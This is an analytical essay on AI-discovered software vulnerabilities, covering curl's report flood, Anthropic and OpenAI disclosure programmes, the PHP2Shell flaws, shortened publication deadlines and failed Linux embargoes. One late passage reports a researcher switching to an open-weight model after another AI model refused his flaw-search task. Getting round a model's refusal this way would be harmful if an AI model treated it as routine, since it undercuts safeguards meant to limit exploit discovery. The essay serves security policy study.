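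Then the finder has to decide whether the fault is a vulnerability or only a bug, and AI systems are weakest here. The answer is often in the project's documentation. PHP's policy excludes malicious code that is valid PHP, faults in non-standard builds and anything in the built-in web server. In *Scrutinize our assessments* and other posts from the autumn of 2026, Stenberg similarly advises that a behaviour described in curl's documentation probably isn't a vulnerability. He sees many reports in which a model has combined options in a sequence that no real program would use. Such bugs can still be worth fixing, and each repair prevents later reports of the same problem. The PHP Foundation, a non-profit that pays some of the language's developers, took on an extra person in September to deal with them (Barron, 2026, *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team*).

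Duplicates are harder for a finder to handle because only the maintainer can see everyone's unpublished reports. A finder can still search published records and merge its own findings that have the same cause. The PHP team uses Daybreak Red, a restricted OpenAI service for security work, to spot different reports that share a root cause.

To rate a flaw's severity, the finder has to explain which input an attacker controls, in what sort of application, and what the attacker gains. Daubois finds that reporters neglect this explanation most often, although it determines the rating.

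A proposed fix helps even if it is imperfect. Stenberg considers a patch that gets 80% of the way valuable because it shows the security team what the reporter thinks is wrong. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains much of the Linux kernel, once asked an AI tool for problems and fixes and got 60. PC Gamer's *Linux kernel maintainer says AI has suddenly become useful for devs* reports that about two-thirds of the patches were right and the rest still pointed to a fairly real problem. The DARPA competition showed that a wrong patch can easily pass every test, so although a patch saves the maintainer some writing, it doesn't reduce how much they have to read.

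Projects have conflicting rules about where to report vulnerabilities, so an automated system that used one channel for all of them would break some projects' rules. PHP asks reporters to submit every suspected vulnerability through a private form and not to open a public issue, even as a reminder. Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked for low- and medium-severity flaws to be reported publicly.

Someone who finds several flaws should agree with the maintainers on how quickly to report them. Stenberg suggests asking whether the team wants separate reports, a single list, or reports spread out over time. He also asks that every report open with a few sentences written by a person. A reporter who can't explain the flaw briefly doesn't understand it yet, and should work on understanding it before sending anything.

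When finders skip these steps, maintainers have to do the checking, as PHP's team did. Between 1 July and 14 October 2026, the team published 15 CVE records and closed 106 reports because they were duplicates, could not be reproduced, or did not describe vulnerabilities. Daubois notes that a crash that doesn't reproduce takes as long to rule out as a real bug takes to confirm. If so, the team spent most of its checking time on reports that led to no advisory, though some of them led to sturdier code.

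### curl: from invented reports to accurate ones

curl began paying rewards for vulnerabilities in April 2019. At the time, finding one took a skilled person many hours, and the money was meant to make those hours worthwhile. Language models removed the hours but left the reward. The project started to receive confident, polite reports about flaws that did not exist. Stenberg's talk dissects one of them: the function it blamed was not in curl, the debugging session was made up, and the crash did not happen. Somebody on the security team still had to read it and establish all that.

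In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg announced that the scheme's last day would be 31 January 2026 and that the aim was to reduce "terror reporting". In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed the incentive "to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith", not AI as such. Stenberg already knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. The project also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub at that point, but moved them back within a month. *curl security moves again* (2026) called the switch to GitHub a mistake.

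The invented reports became rare, and a larger number of accurate ones replaced them. Stenberg calls this period "high-quality chaos". It frustrates maintainers less than the earlier period did but may take more of their time, because they can't dismiss a careful report at a glance. Stenberg estimates that each report takes hours to days of work, most of it spent deciding whether the problem is a vulnerability. Fixing a confirmed vulnerability is usually quick. By November 2026, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year.

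In May, the project received five findings from its first scan by Claude Mythos Preview, though the team had expected a long list. After several hours' work, the team had confirmed one low-severity vulnerability, which Stenberg planned to publish with version 8.21.0, the release that also fixed the password mix-up. Three other findings described behaviour that curl's documentation already covered, and the team judged the last to be "just a bug" (*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, 2026). Many people took the result as praise for curl's code. Stenberg replied in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that the code's condition was the result of relentless work, not an accident. But there was still more than a little left to find, as became clear in the autumn.

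On 15 September Luna Tong of Anthropic reported one of the worst curl flaws in a long time, found with the company's new OSS Scanner. When curl uploaded a file to a malicious server, the server could interrupt the transfer so that curl kept a reference to memory it had already released. The server could then fill that memory with its own data and, in the worst case, run code on the user's machine. curl's security team confirmed the flaw within hours. They rated it "high" rather than "critical" because an attack needed an upload of about the right size, knowledge of the victim's processor and a particular pattern of memory use, and would most likely only crash the program. curl shortened its release cycle from eight weeks to six and released the fix on 14 October, along with fixes for twenty-one less serious flaws. Stenberg (2026) had announced the flaws beforehand in *Twenty-two pending curl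 vulnerabilities*. Stenberg praised Tong's report, which included a complete working environment for reproducing the attack.

Stenberg said the volume of reports had still left the key maintainers overloaded and "brought to the brink", and he presented handling low- and medium-severity flaws in public as a survival measure. Over 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity. In public, anyone can help to judge a report, check the fix or look for related mistakes before the release. Attackers can read the reports too, and Stenberg concedes that this gives them slightly more time to attack users. He thinks a serious flaw is unlikely to be filed publicly by mistake, because it is "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem. The project had considered ignoring low-severity flaws, but the CVE programme has an appeals process, so somebody else would have assigned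 the records anyway.

Ten days after the new policy took effect, the curl project received an automated e-mail from Anthropic listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The e-mail came because a maintainer had enrolled the project in the OSS Scanner service. Stenberg reports the verdicts on these claims in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

| | Mythos Preview, May 2026 | OSS Scanner, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |
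| Confirmed, all low severity | 1 (20%) | 5 (11%) |
| Ordinary bugs | 1 (20%) | 36 (80%) |
| No bug, or plainly wrong | 3 (60%) | 4 (9%) |

In the November batch, 91% of the reports identified real bugs, but only 11% identified vulnerabilities, which was below curl's average for the year. About 43% of ordinary reports had turned out to be just bugs. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities. Part of the difference arose because curl had recently raised its bar for a low-severity flaw. A developer's accuracy rate means little unless readers know whether it counts faults or vulnerabilities, and whose definition it uses.

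One of the 45 patches would have changed correct code in curl and introduced the vulnerability it was meant to fix. A few of the others were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to read an overlong report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open when Stenberg wrote his account, and he was wondering whether to stay in the programme if the findings remained so minor.

### How AI developers hand over what they find

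Anthropic has used two methods. For most of the flaws that Mythos Preview found in open-source code, people checked each finding before a maintainer heard of it. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes the company as saying that by 22 May it had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 projects, a subset of those found, because human review was the slowest step. With the OSS Scanner, a project asks to join, Anthropic scans it at intervals, and the results arrive by automated email, apparently without a person having checked each one. Maintainers get the findings sooner but have to sort them themselves. In curl's case, Stenberg filed the 45 reports himself over several days to soften the effect on the team.

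OpenAI has gone further in lending people to maintainers. Its Patch the Planet programme began in June 2026 with engineers from Trail of Bits, and its other partners are HackerOne and the security firm Calif. Each engagement starts with consulting the maintainer, and engineers review findings before passing them on and help write patches and tests, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. In the first week they found hundreds of bugs and filed 51 issues and 64 proposed code changes across 19 projects (Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026)), so at least some maintainers received finished work to approve rather than only a description of a problem.

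By November OpenAI had automated much of this as well. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes one run on the Linux kernel that validated 948 flaws that could give an ordinary user wider control of a machine. The system generated a patch for each flaw, and the run cost $1.2 million in model use, or roughly $1,270 per flaw.

Human review by the finder is the better default for a small project, because it gives the work to the party that chose to search. But review is slow, and details of both verified and unverified flaws stay on the developer's computers in the meantime. A project with paid security staff and its own AI tools may reasonably prefer the raw findings. The maintainer should choose, as curl did when it joined.

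Outsiders can't easily check what a developer is holding back. Anthropic's dashboard, for example, lists its reports by identifier and withholds each project's name until a fix exists. A cryptographic hash can supply part of the missing proof. It is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and nobody can feasibly rebuild the file from it or make a second file that matches it. The finder writes up a flaw, adds random characters so that nobody can identify a short text by testing guesses, and publishes only the fingerprint. After the fix, the finder publishes the full text, and anyone can recompute the fingerprint to confirm that the report existed on the earlier date. In April 2026, Anthropic published such hashes for Mythos Preview findings that hadn't yet been fixed.

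Publishing a hash of a report secures credit for a discovery without exposing users, and it lets critics measure how long a developer kept a flaw private. It does not show that the report was correct or that the maintainer received it. A developer could also publish many hashes and later reveal only the reports that proved right, so the proof is most useful when the developer eventually reveals every hashed report.

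### The PHP flaws and OpenAI's five stages

On 21 October 2026 PHP released fixes for two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell. By some estimates more than 70% of websites run PHP. In the first flaw, if a request reached PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid. On a common server setup with default settings, a stranger could use this to run code on the machine. The second flaw let one request use memory that had belonged to an earlier one.

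AI built on earlier human work to discover the first problem. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces that work to 2024, when a developer noticed signs of the problem while repairing something else. The team suspected it might be exploitable but found no concrete way to exploit it, and they gave priority to more obviously dangerous problems. Each possible fix had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs or forcing changes on many outside extensions. The team worked by consensus and could not agree on a fix, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls the delay a "structural failure".

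On 11 August 2026, twelve days after Calif began auditing PHP under Patch the Planet, one of its researchers reported a working remote attack with the same root cause. OpenAI independently reported that cause the same day. OpenAI and Wiz, another security firm, later reported more ways to exploit the flaw. Fixing it became the top priority for all of the foundation's security staff, who eventually worked through weekends. OpenAI's 21 October post, also titled *Patch the Planet*, says the company led the coalition that responded, while PHP's maintainers were in charge of the fixes and the release.

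On 20 October, two days before the planned release, the identifiers of the two flaws began to circulate online. The PHP Foundation says that Chainguard, a software security company, broke the embargo (Gooding, 2026, *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*). Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, judged the process in some ways a model of cooperation, but one that broke down "at the moment of truth". Many site owners took their sites offline as a precaution.

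Attackers may have known about the flaws before the leak. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them four days before the patches, which was about three days before the identifiers circulated. Syed and Khan caution that nobody knows whether such attempts succeeded on real systems, and that the evidence doesn't show that the attackers used AI.

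OpenAI used this response to draw up a general plan for critical flaws that affect many products at once. Zorz (2026) sets out the plan's five stages in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*.

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, build a fix and test it, partly by having AI models look for ways around the patch and for related flaws.
2. Selected organisations get a head start. A distributor can adapt the fix to older releases, and a security company can write filters that block the attack.
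3. The responders inform governments. For PHP, these included CISA, two White House bodies and international partners.
4. Once the fix and the publication plan have settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, providers and operators.
5. After the release, the responders publish guidance and keep helping while operators install the patch.

An organisation's claim to early notice depends on its role in protecting others, how long it needs to act and whether it can keep a secret. Maintainers make the final decision, and each participant receives only the information its task requires. The group reconsiders the timetable if attackers start using the flaw, news of it leaks, a public code change reveals it, or slow repair puts users at greater risk.

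Most of this is ordinary coordinated disclosure on a large scale. Emphasizing maintainers' authority and attacking the patch before release are both sensible. But the PHP experience raises doubts about the plan's early and late stages. The early stages did not catch every related flaw. About two weeks after the release, a PHP developer found another, rated 9.2 out of 10, with a program that checks for the mistake the first two had in common. *The wrong crash* (Bergmann, 2026) gives the rule the program enforces, that data PHP keeps from one request to the next must never refer to memory belonging to a finished request. PHP released the fix for that flaw on 19 November. The later stages share the findings with more recipients, any of whom could leak them. OpenAI itself has asked maintainers and operators how to weigh broad early notice against that risk.

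The plan also takes a lot of work. Several organisations spent two months on two flaws, and OpenAI expects similar findings "to increase sharply in the coming months". No project could handle thousands of flaws this way, so the plan only works if someone first picks out the few that deserve it.

### Who may decide what

Syed and Khan use the PHP case to illustrate a general problem. Many people handle a report, and they can easily treat convincing evidence as permission to act on it. Their framework separates the evidence for a flaw, its verification by independent organisations, and the human authority to disclose it, and requires different amounts of each for different actions.

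| Action | Evidence needed | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Report privately to the maintainer | Credible observations, with doubts stated | A responsible human reviewer |
| Tell another organisation | A reason to think it is exposed, and a verified contact | The maintainer's or coordinator's delegate |
| Publish an advisory | A reviewed text and up-to-date evidence | Designated people, who sign it |
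| Send an emergency warning | A credible urgent signal, with few details | The person on call |

Each approval applies to one exact version of the evidence, the text and the list of recipients. If any of these changes, the approval lapses. A hash of the report is therefore not enough, since someone could add a recipient without changing the report. AI systems may summarise evidence, suggest recipients or draft a fix, but they can't sign on a person's behalf or change an embargo.

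The distinction between the first and third rows is the most useful part. A maintainer should hear of a likely flaw before it is fully proven, and that early message shouldn't count as a decision to publish. The experiment behind the framework is much weaker support. Syed and Khan wrote 27 kinds of request, one valid and 26 with a single fault each, and made 25 copies of each. Their software accepted the 25 valid requests and rejected the other 650, which shows that it follows its own rules. PHP's maintainers did not use the framework, and it would not obviously have helped them, because a recipient can still leak information that was properly shared with it.

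### Everything at once, or at a pace the maintainer can bear

A developer with a hundred findings in one project can send them all today or send the worst first and the rest as the maintainer has time. The case for sending everything is that only the maintainer can repair the code or see that ten findings have one cause, and that others may soon find the same flaws. Stenberg said that if curl had not asked for Anthropic's 45 findings, someone else would probably have found and reported them separately.

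Putting serious reports first gets them read sooner, and this works as well when all the reports arrive together as when they arrive a few at a time. Suppose a team can assess five reports a day and receives 45 at once, one of them serious. If the team reads them in random order, it reaches the serious one on about the fifth day on average and on the ninth at worst. If the finder puts the serious one first, the team reads it on the first day and still finishes the rest on the ninth.

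Pacing also gives the finder time to reproduce minor flaws, merge duplicate reports and write patches, which the maintainer would otherwise have to do. Some reports will become unnecessary while they wait because the code has changed. A slower flow also leaves maintainers time for the rest of the project and makes them less likely to give up, which would be worse for users than almost any delay to a low-severity fix.

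The objection to pacing reports is that known flaws stay open while the maintainers who could fix them are unaware of them and an attacker may be looking at the same code. The PHP case makes this objection hard to dismiss, because two parties reported the same cause on the same day and somebody tried an attack before the fix was released.

A finder can reasonably hold back reports of minor flaws when a project is overloaded. A flaw stays open until the maintainer repairs it and users install the repair, so sending more reports than the maintainer has time to handle does not get flaws fixed sooner. The finder should still ask before waiting, because the maintainer may have more capacity than the finder assumes, or may want at least a list of what is coming. High and critical flaws should go to the maintainer at once, whatever pace the two have agreed for the rest, because a team will drop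 other work for them, as curl did in September. How long a finder may wait before publishing is a separate matter.

The reply also depends on the severity ratings being right. AI systems and human reporters tend to exaggerate severity, so a flaw rated low is seldom worse than it looks. The PHP memory flaw was an exception. In 2024, capable developers examined it, found no way to exploit it and prioritized other work. Less than two years later, researchers with better tools found a way to use it to take over web servers. A finder who holds back reports of minor flaws should retest those flaws whenever a stronger model appears, and tell the maintainer immediately if a rating rises.

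## Setting a publication deadline when others can find the same flaw

Someone who reports a flaw privately usually sets a date for publishing the details. The deadline puts pressure on the maintainer to act, because publishing a flaw that has no fix endangers users and embarrasses the project. A longer deadline allows a more careful repair but gives attackers more time to find the flaw.

Publishing an unrepaired flaw usually puts that program's users at greater risk. The benefit goes mainly to users of other programs, whose maintainers see that the finder enforces its deadlines. The finder loses that benefit if it grants exceptions freely, but if it never grants any, it will eventually expose a great many people to attack.

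### The current terms of Project Zero and Anthropic

Project Zero, a Google team that searches widely used software for flaws, made 90 days the customary deadline. In its early days, it published Apple and Microsoft flaws when the companies missed that deadline. After the resulting controversy, it added a 14-day grace period for vendors that had already scheduled a patch, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015). From 2021, under its "90+30" rule, it waited another 30 days before publishing the details of any flaw fixed within 90 days, so that users could install the fix.

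On 13 November 2026 Project Zero dropped the extra month. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it now publishes the details on day 90 whether or not a fix exists. It plans to cut the period to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Project Zero kürzt Fristen auf bis zu 30 Tage* that the same timetable applies to minor and critical flaws.

The change affects fast and slow vendors differently. Suppose a vendor releases a patch on day 47. The old rule would have published the details on day 77, and the current one publishes them on day 90, so for now the vendor's users have 43 days to install the patch instead of 30. They will have 13 days under the 60-day rule, and under the 30-day rule the details will come out 17 days before the patch.

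According to Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, Project Zero no longer values the extra month because keeping quiet after a patch creates a false sense of secrecy. Attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that the team treats the delay as zero, which she calls "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". The team also can't negotiate with a vendor over each flaw, because it now finds several a week in products where it once found a few a year.

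Anthropic announced its own reduction three days later. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) argues that the old period assumed a flaw would stay private for months, an assumption the company no longer holds. The detailed terms are in Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
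| Reports made in December 2026 | 90 days | 90 days |
| Later reports | 60 days from 2 February 2027, 30 days from 3 January 2028 | From 1 January 2027, 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 for others |
| Attackers already use the flaw | 7 days | 7 days, with a possible 7 more |
| Extension on request | None | 14 days, if the maintainer is making progress |
| Full details after an early patch | On the deadline | Normally 30 days after the patch |
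| Other exceptions | Where publication would probably harm users on a vast scale (five cases in 12 years) | Critical infrastructure, changes to technical standards, unusually complex repairs |

Unlike Project Zero, which has removed most of its own discretion, Anthropic has kept a good deal. If a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator and then publishes on schedule. If Anthropic and the maintainer disagree about severity, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating. This is courteous to people who know the code, but it also gives a busy maintainer a reason to rate a high-severity flaw as medium to gain 15 days.

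The new periods don't cover findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from the OSS Scanner. Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that Anthropic did not say which deadline applies to those findings. The 45 reports that curl received in November are among these unreviewed findings.

Anthropic has not always kept to its existing 90-day deadline. In June 2026 the security firm VulnCheck counted ten findings that had passed 90 days without publication, and 168 more that would pass it within a month. In November Anthropic acknowledged that it still held overdue reports of high and critical flaws, and it gave those maintainers 30 more days. Anthropic may have had good reasons to wait in each case, but a maintainer who has seen a 90-day deadline pass without consequences may not take a 30-day one very seriously.

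### How likely it is that someone else has the flaw

The case for shorter deadlines depends largely on how often others find the same flaw. The best-known estimates date from 2017, before AI systems could find such flaws. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, a US research institute, examined more than 200 exploits that a private group had kept secret. They estimated that outsiders would find and publish about 5.7% of the underlying flaws within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, and concluded that someone else found 15 to 20% of them within a year.

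The estimates differ mainly because the researchers counted different things. RAND studied exploits from a group that wanted its flaws to stay hidden. It counted a rediscovery only if the second finder made it public, so it missed rivals who also kept quiet. Herr and his colleagues counted duplicate reports about popular software, which many people were searching at once, often for rewards. Their higher estimate is the better guide for a browser, while RAND's may suit a program that few people examine.

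A simple formula turns either estimate into a risk for a given deadline. Suppose others find a flaw at a constant average rate of *h* times a year. The chance that at least one of them has it after *t* years is

1 − exp(−*ht*)

where exp is the exponential function. RAND's 5.7% after one year corresponds to a rate of about 0.059. Ninety days is about 0.247 years, so the chance that someone else finds the flaw in that time is 1 − exp(−0.059 × 0.247), or about 1.4%.

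Nobody has published a comparable rate for 2026. Anthropic reports seeing more rediscovery as models improve, but gives no figure. The last column below uses a hypothetical rate ten times RAND's to show the effect of such an increase.

| Time kept secret | RAND's estimate | 20% a year, the top of the higher estimate | Ten times RAND's rate (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
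| 30 days | 0.5% | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| 90 days | 1.4% | 5.4% | 13.5% |
| 180 days | 2.9% | 10.4% | 25% |
| 1 year | 5.7% | 20% | 44% |

These percentages matter more when a finder holds thousands of flaws. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to maintainers, according to the company's disclosure dashboard. If all of them stayed secret for 90 days, other people would find about 73 at RAND's rate and about 685 at the assumed rate. Some of those people would be honest researchers who would report the flaw again, so the formula gives the risk that someone else finds a flaw, not the risk of an attack.

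By the same formula, a 90-day deadline would have to fall to nine days to cancel out the assumed tenfold increase in the rate. Neither organisation proposes a deadline that short for ordinary flaws, presumably because few maintainers could meet it. If the increase really is tenfold, a 30-day deadline still leaves users with more than three times the old risk.

The assumption of a constant rate is the weakest part of the calculation. For Android, Herr and his colleagues found that 20% of flaws had a second finder within 90 days, but only a little over 21% within 120. Duplicates nearly stopped after the early period, which makes sense if a new tool or technique leads several people to the same flaw at once, while other flaws remain obscure for years.

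AI probably strengthens this clustering, because thousands of people can ask the same model similar questions. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how Himanshu Anand, a security analyst, reported a serious flaw in an online shop in April 2026. The vendor replied that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. If the ten earlier reports had arrived at random at a steady average pace, the chance of another in any given week would have been about 81%. No practical deadline would keep such a flaw secret. Anand also asks how many other people found it and didn't report it.

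A developer noticed signs of the PHP memory flaw in 2024, but as far as anyone knows, nobody used it for well over a year. Then two groups reported its cause on the same day. An average rate of rediscovery would have been misleading both during the quiet period and when the reports arrived. A finder needs to know how easily current tools can find the particular flaw.

### Embargoes that failed in 2026

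Two Linux flaws in the spring showed several ways secrecy can fail. Both let an ordinary user of a machine take full control of it. Xint Code, a team at the security firm Theori, found the first, Copy Fail, with an AI scan that took about an hour. Copy Fail affected nearly every Linux distribution released since 2017. Hyunwoo Kim, a security researcher, found the second, Dirty Frag, after seeing that the fix for Copy Fail did not go far enough.

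| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 March | The finders report Copy Fail to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the system |
| Late April | The finders publish Copy Fail with a working exploit. Kim reports the related flaw, and nine hours later Kuan-Ting Chen independently reports it too |
| 5 May | A repair for part of Dirty Frag appears in the kernel's public code |
| 7 May | An outsider publishes an exploit built from that repair, and Kim publishes the full details |
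| 10 May | A repair for the other part follows |
| 12 May | The planned end of the embargo |

The disclosure of Copy Fail was poorly coordinated. Its finders gave the kernel's developers about five weeks' notice, and a patch existed long before publication. But they appear to have told only those developers and not the major distributors, according to the vulnerability analyst Will Dormann, who posts as wdormann. The flaw did get a CVE record, but few people were likely to notice it among the roughly 488 the kernel gets each month, a figure given by another forum user, marshray (2026). The Decoder reports that attackers were using the flaw within days of publication.

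The parties disagreed about who was to blame. One critic on the oss-security mailing list, where open-source developers discuss vulnerabilities, called the kernel's disclosure process opaque and seemingly hostile. Greg Kroah-Hartman replied by asking whether it was hostile to distributors "that do not follow the stable kernel releases". In his view, anyone who installs each kernel update already has the fix and needs no private warning. Distributors that keep older versions for their customers can't easily install every update.

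The embargo on Dirty Frag failed the day it was meant to start protecting the distributors. Kernel developers commonly repair networking flaws in public and tell only a closed list why the change matters, so the embargo kept only that explanation secret. Another developer, Brad Spengler, said publicly that the change resembled Copy Fail. In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, SiCk (2026) describes reading the changed code, recognising the flaw and building an exploit, with no contact with anyone inside the embargo and no knowledge of the planned date.

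One exploit was already public when the maintainers on the distributors' list asked Kim to publish the details at once, InfoQ (2026) reports. No distribution had a patch ready. Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours, according to The Decoder.

Press reports attributed the early exposure to people who had found the flaw independently or to "an unrelated third-party", a phrase quoted in iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*. SiCk's first-hand account points instead to the public fix as the source, though it covers only SiCk's exploit. James (2026), a Gentoo developer, welcomed the correction on the oss-security list because it showed how quickly people now turn fixes into exploits. The real evidence of rediscovery in this case is Chen's report, which came nine hours after Kim's and did no harm because Chen told the developers privately.

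SiCk's message doesn't mention AI, and an expert could have read such a change ten years ago, but with AI, reading every change takes little effort. In an informal test with one run per model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 all identified the Dirty Frag repair as a security fix when given the change and its description. Given only the changed lines, Gemini's answer was a definite yes, ChatGPT's was probably yes and Claude's was probably no.

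Other cases suggest how short the delay has become. The timeline in Calif's *Claude + Humans vs nginx* (2026) shows that in March, outsiders spotted a security fix in the web server nginx on the day it was released. Anand used a language model to build an exploit in 30 minutes from a published patch for React, a popular tool for building websites. This used to take experienced specialists days.

Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, reported the shortest delay on record. In August he posted a proposed fix for cohttp, an OCaml library for web traffic, for public discussion, which would normally take a few days. About ten minutes later, his own website was receiving requests that tried to exploit that type of flaw, according to his account as quoted by Willison (2026). Public websites receive many types of hostile requests all day,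 so the timing doesn't prove that someone had read the fix. Madhavapeddy then tried the search himself, and *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes him as saying that his own AI agents could find the flaw from a rough idea of it, before any patch existed.

That result raises a question about Project Zero's practice of announcing its reports. Since July 2025 the team has published the vendor, product and date of each report within about a week of sending it, which helps companies that build on the product prepare for a fix. Willis (2025) wrote that the notice would not help attackers because it contained no technical details. A product name is a much weaker clue than Madhavapeddy's rough description and is probably still harmless for a large product, but it may narrow the search a good deal for a small library. Anthropic's dashboard avoids the problem by withholding both the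 project's name and the type of bug until the disclosure period ends.

### Shorter deadlines, and the case of PHP

Project Zero, Anthropic and Anand all want less time between report and publication. Shorter deadlines suit vendors with paid security staff and automatic updates, such as browser makers and cloud companies. They can also suit a well-run open-source project such as nginx, which released its fix 14 days after Calif's report, within a 30-day deadline.

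PHP, the software behind most of the web, is a harder test because its fix took 71 days. Its maintainers received the first working attack on 11 August 2026 and released the fix on 21 October. Under a strict 30-day deadline, the finder would have published on 10 September, or on 24 September with a 14-day extension. Even a 60-day deadline would have ended on 10 October, 11 days before the fix came out. Both organisations would have needed the exception that their policies allow in such a case.

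But 71 days was also long enough for others to find the flaw. Besides the two groups that reported the cause on 11 August, the security firm Wiz found it with its own AI tools on 19 August. PHP took four weeks to acknowledge Wiz's report, according to Wiz's timeline, which Willison (2026) reproduces. A shorter deadline might have forced an earlier decision about which imperfect repair to accept, but it might equally have led to a bad repair. By Kim's analysis, one of the repairs made after Dirty Frag accidentally opened a further flaw, which remained for about nine days.

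Administrative delays also use up the time before a short deadline. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, says that GitHub used to assign a CVE identifier in two or three days but was taking three to four weeks by August 2026. He has had to release fixes marked "CVE-PENDING". So a maintainer who fixes a flaw promptly under a 30-day rule may still have no identifier to give users when the details come out.

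### Releasing the fix quietly, or working in the open

Some maintainers would rather drop the embargo than shorten it. On the oss-security list, Linux developer Tarreau (2026) wrote that "embargoes now play against security", because users stay exposed for as long as the maintainer waits. He removes unneeded details from the description of a fix, merges the fix and issues a release immediately. He was replying to Jacob Bachmeyer, who had argued that people should treat any flaw found by a language model as already public, because someone else who asks a similar question will get a similar result.

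Tarreau's method avoids the mistake made with Dirty Frag, where the repair was public for days before distributors could ship it. It works best when most users take their updates straight from the project. Because the fix is silent, users see no reason to hurry, and a distributor that selects fixes one by one may overlook an important one. Hiding the reason for a change will also protect users less as models get better at reading code.

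Stanley (2026), who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large open-source projects, considered making reports public as soon as they arrive. His projects allow embargoes of up to 90 days, but so many reports were arriving that some leaked by accident. Developers were also pasting secret reports into public AI services to get help fixing the flaws. Working in the open would let many more people help.

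Stanley's colleagues gave him reasons to keep the embargoes. Some AI companies promise not to learn from what business customers type. New data took about six months to reach public models, which is longer than any embargo his projects allow. And searching with AI still takes time and money, so an attacker might not look in the right place. The first two points address the worry about leaks through AI services, but they don't affect rediscovery, since a model can find a flaw it has never read about. Stanley decided to keep using embargoes only where necessary. curl's rule of keeping only serious flaws private is a sensible version of the same compromise.

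### Continuous releases, and longer embargoes for a few systems

Madhavapeddy's remedy is faster patching and release processes, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026). A reader's summary on Schneier's blog lists three of his proposals: developing fixes in private, releasing software continuously, and "virtual patching", in which a network provider filters out attacks until the repaired program is in place.

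Continuous release suits websites, phone apps and other software that the supplier can update without asking anyone. It needs good automatic tests and a way to undo a bad update, which a small volunteer project may not have. Developing fixes in private leaves fewer outsiders to catch mistakes. A filter can be quick to install, but only services behind a provider that offers filtering can use it, and an attacker may find a way around it.

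None of this helps much with a power station's control system or a medical device, whose operators may have to test a patch for weeks and then wait for a planned shutdown. Anthropic says it will agree a timetable with the vendor when patches are this hard to deploy, or when the flaw is in a technical standard that many products share. Project Zero allows exceptions only if publication would probably cause enormous harm that a delay would help prevent. A longer embargo makes sense in those cases because an attacker could do great damage and users can't act quickly on a warning.

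A longer embargo gives others more time to find the flaw. At the assumed tenfold rate, the chance that someone does so within 180 days is about 25%. Operators therefore need some protection before the patch is available, such as disconnecting the affected part from the internet. A long embargo only adds to the danger if nobody uses it to arrange this protection.

A finder can also check whether a particular flaw is likely to stay secret. Madhavapeddy ran such a check when his agents searched for the cohttp flaw, partly using DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model he switched to after Claude Fable refused the task. If a model that anyone can download finds a flaw from an ordinary request to examine the code, the finder should assume that others have found it too and press for a fix within days. A longer embargo is easier to defend if repeated attempts with the best available models fail to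 find the flaw, at least until the next model comes out.

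## Whether repairs keep up with reports

A publication deadline can speed up a repair only if the maintainer has time to make it. A maintainer who receives ten valid reports a week and can fix four falls six further behind every week, whatever deadlines the finders set. After a year the backlog is 312 reports, and it keeps growing until fewer reports arrive or repairs get faster.

### Repair as a queue

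Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, turns this arithmetic into a model of an organisation with many connected computer systems. Suppose a system contains *U* undiscovered flaws, and people working without AI find a share *s* of them each month. AI multiplies that pace by *k*, and a fraction *θ* of the findings need action. The number of flaws that join the repair queue each month is then

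*θ* × *k* × *s* × *U*

The backlog stays under control only while this number is below *μ*, the number of flaws the team can repair in a month. It starts to grow once AI speeds up discovery by more than *μ* / (*θsU*).

If a program has 200 undiscovered flaws and people find 1% of them a month, its team receives two reports a month. A team that can make six repairs a month could keep up with AI tripling the pace of discovery, assuming every report needs a repair. At ten times the old pace, 20 reports arrive in the first month and the team falls 14 repairs behind.

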